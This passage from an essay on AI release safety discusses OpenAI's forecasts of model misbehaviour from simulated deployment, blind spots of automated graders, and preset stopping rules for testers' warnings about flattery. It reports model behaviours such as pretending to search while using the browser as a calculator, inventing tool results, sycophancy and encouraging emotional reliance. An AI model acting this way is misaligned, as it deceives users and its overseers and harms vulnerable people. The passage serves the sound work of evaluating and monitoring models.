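The closest recent equivalent to a classical confirmation run comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts for the newer model. After release, the same grader counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real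 conversations with that model.

For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the model's release but froze them before looking at the outcomes. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
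| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across GPT-5 releases, the median forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts were very good, but the one for emotional reliance, one of the behaviours closest to what went wrong in 2025, predicted a small fall when the rate rose to two and a half times its old level. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, although they did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

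Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They could do this because they had published numerical predictions that could turn out wrong. An engineer would also give a prediction interval for each behaviour, so that everyone knew in advance which errors counted as failures.

The method would not necessarily have stopped HH. None of the 20 categories specifically covers flattery, and the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the forecast can match the outcome perfectly even when the grader misses a fault. The team also runs an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have found the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1. Flattery would have been common enough for such a search to find, but only if the search counted it as a fault.

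### Weighing a tester's warning

The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. When a few testers feel that something is off, they have no measurement to compare with a trial's results, and their tastes may differ from users'. Some of OpenAI's testers were also more concerned about tone and style. If every such objection blocked a release, OpenAI would release very little.

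Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 35 faulty ones and 190 sound ones, so about five objections in six would be false alarms. Ignoring the objections would let all 50 faulty updates through, while treating every objection as a veto would block more than five sound updates for every faulty one.

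The testers objected to something that user approval does not measure, so a large trial doesn't resolve their objection either. More users only make the estimate of approval more precise.

A stopping rule set in advance can require a new measurement when testers raise a warning. For example, if two of five testers name the same problem before seeing the trial results, the launch could be delayed until a blind test of that problem is done. For flattery, judges who don't know which model is which would read 200 pairs of answers, one from the new version and one from a fixed reference model, and pick the more flattering answer in each pair. The launch would stop if they picked the new version more than 114 times. An update no more flattering than the reference would fail about 2% of the time, and one that judges find more flattering in 60% of pairs would fail about 79% of the time.

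If every serious fault is at least that noticeable, this rule would block about 28 of the 35 faulty updates that testers object to and only about 4 of the 190 sound ones. It would still miss the 15 faulty updates that no tester notices. The 200 judgments might take a few people an afternoon.

Offline and online measures can still conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update that August, has no section on sycophancy but reports a test using long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. This decision had a better basis than the one in 2025 because the online experiments measured the behaviour itself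 as well as whether users were pleased. But the failures a short online experiment is most likely to miss are rare ones in vulnerable users' conversations, so a rule should specify how many such conversations the experiment must include before it can overrule the offline test.

Commercial pressure is another reason to set the rule before seeing the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team with that goal will find it hard to choose a fair threshold for flattery after seeing a trial in which the flattering version brings more people back.
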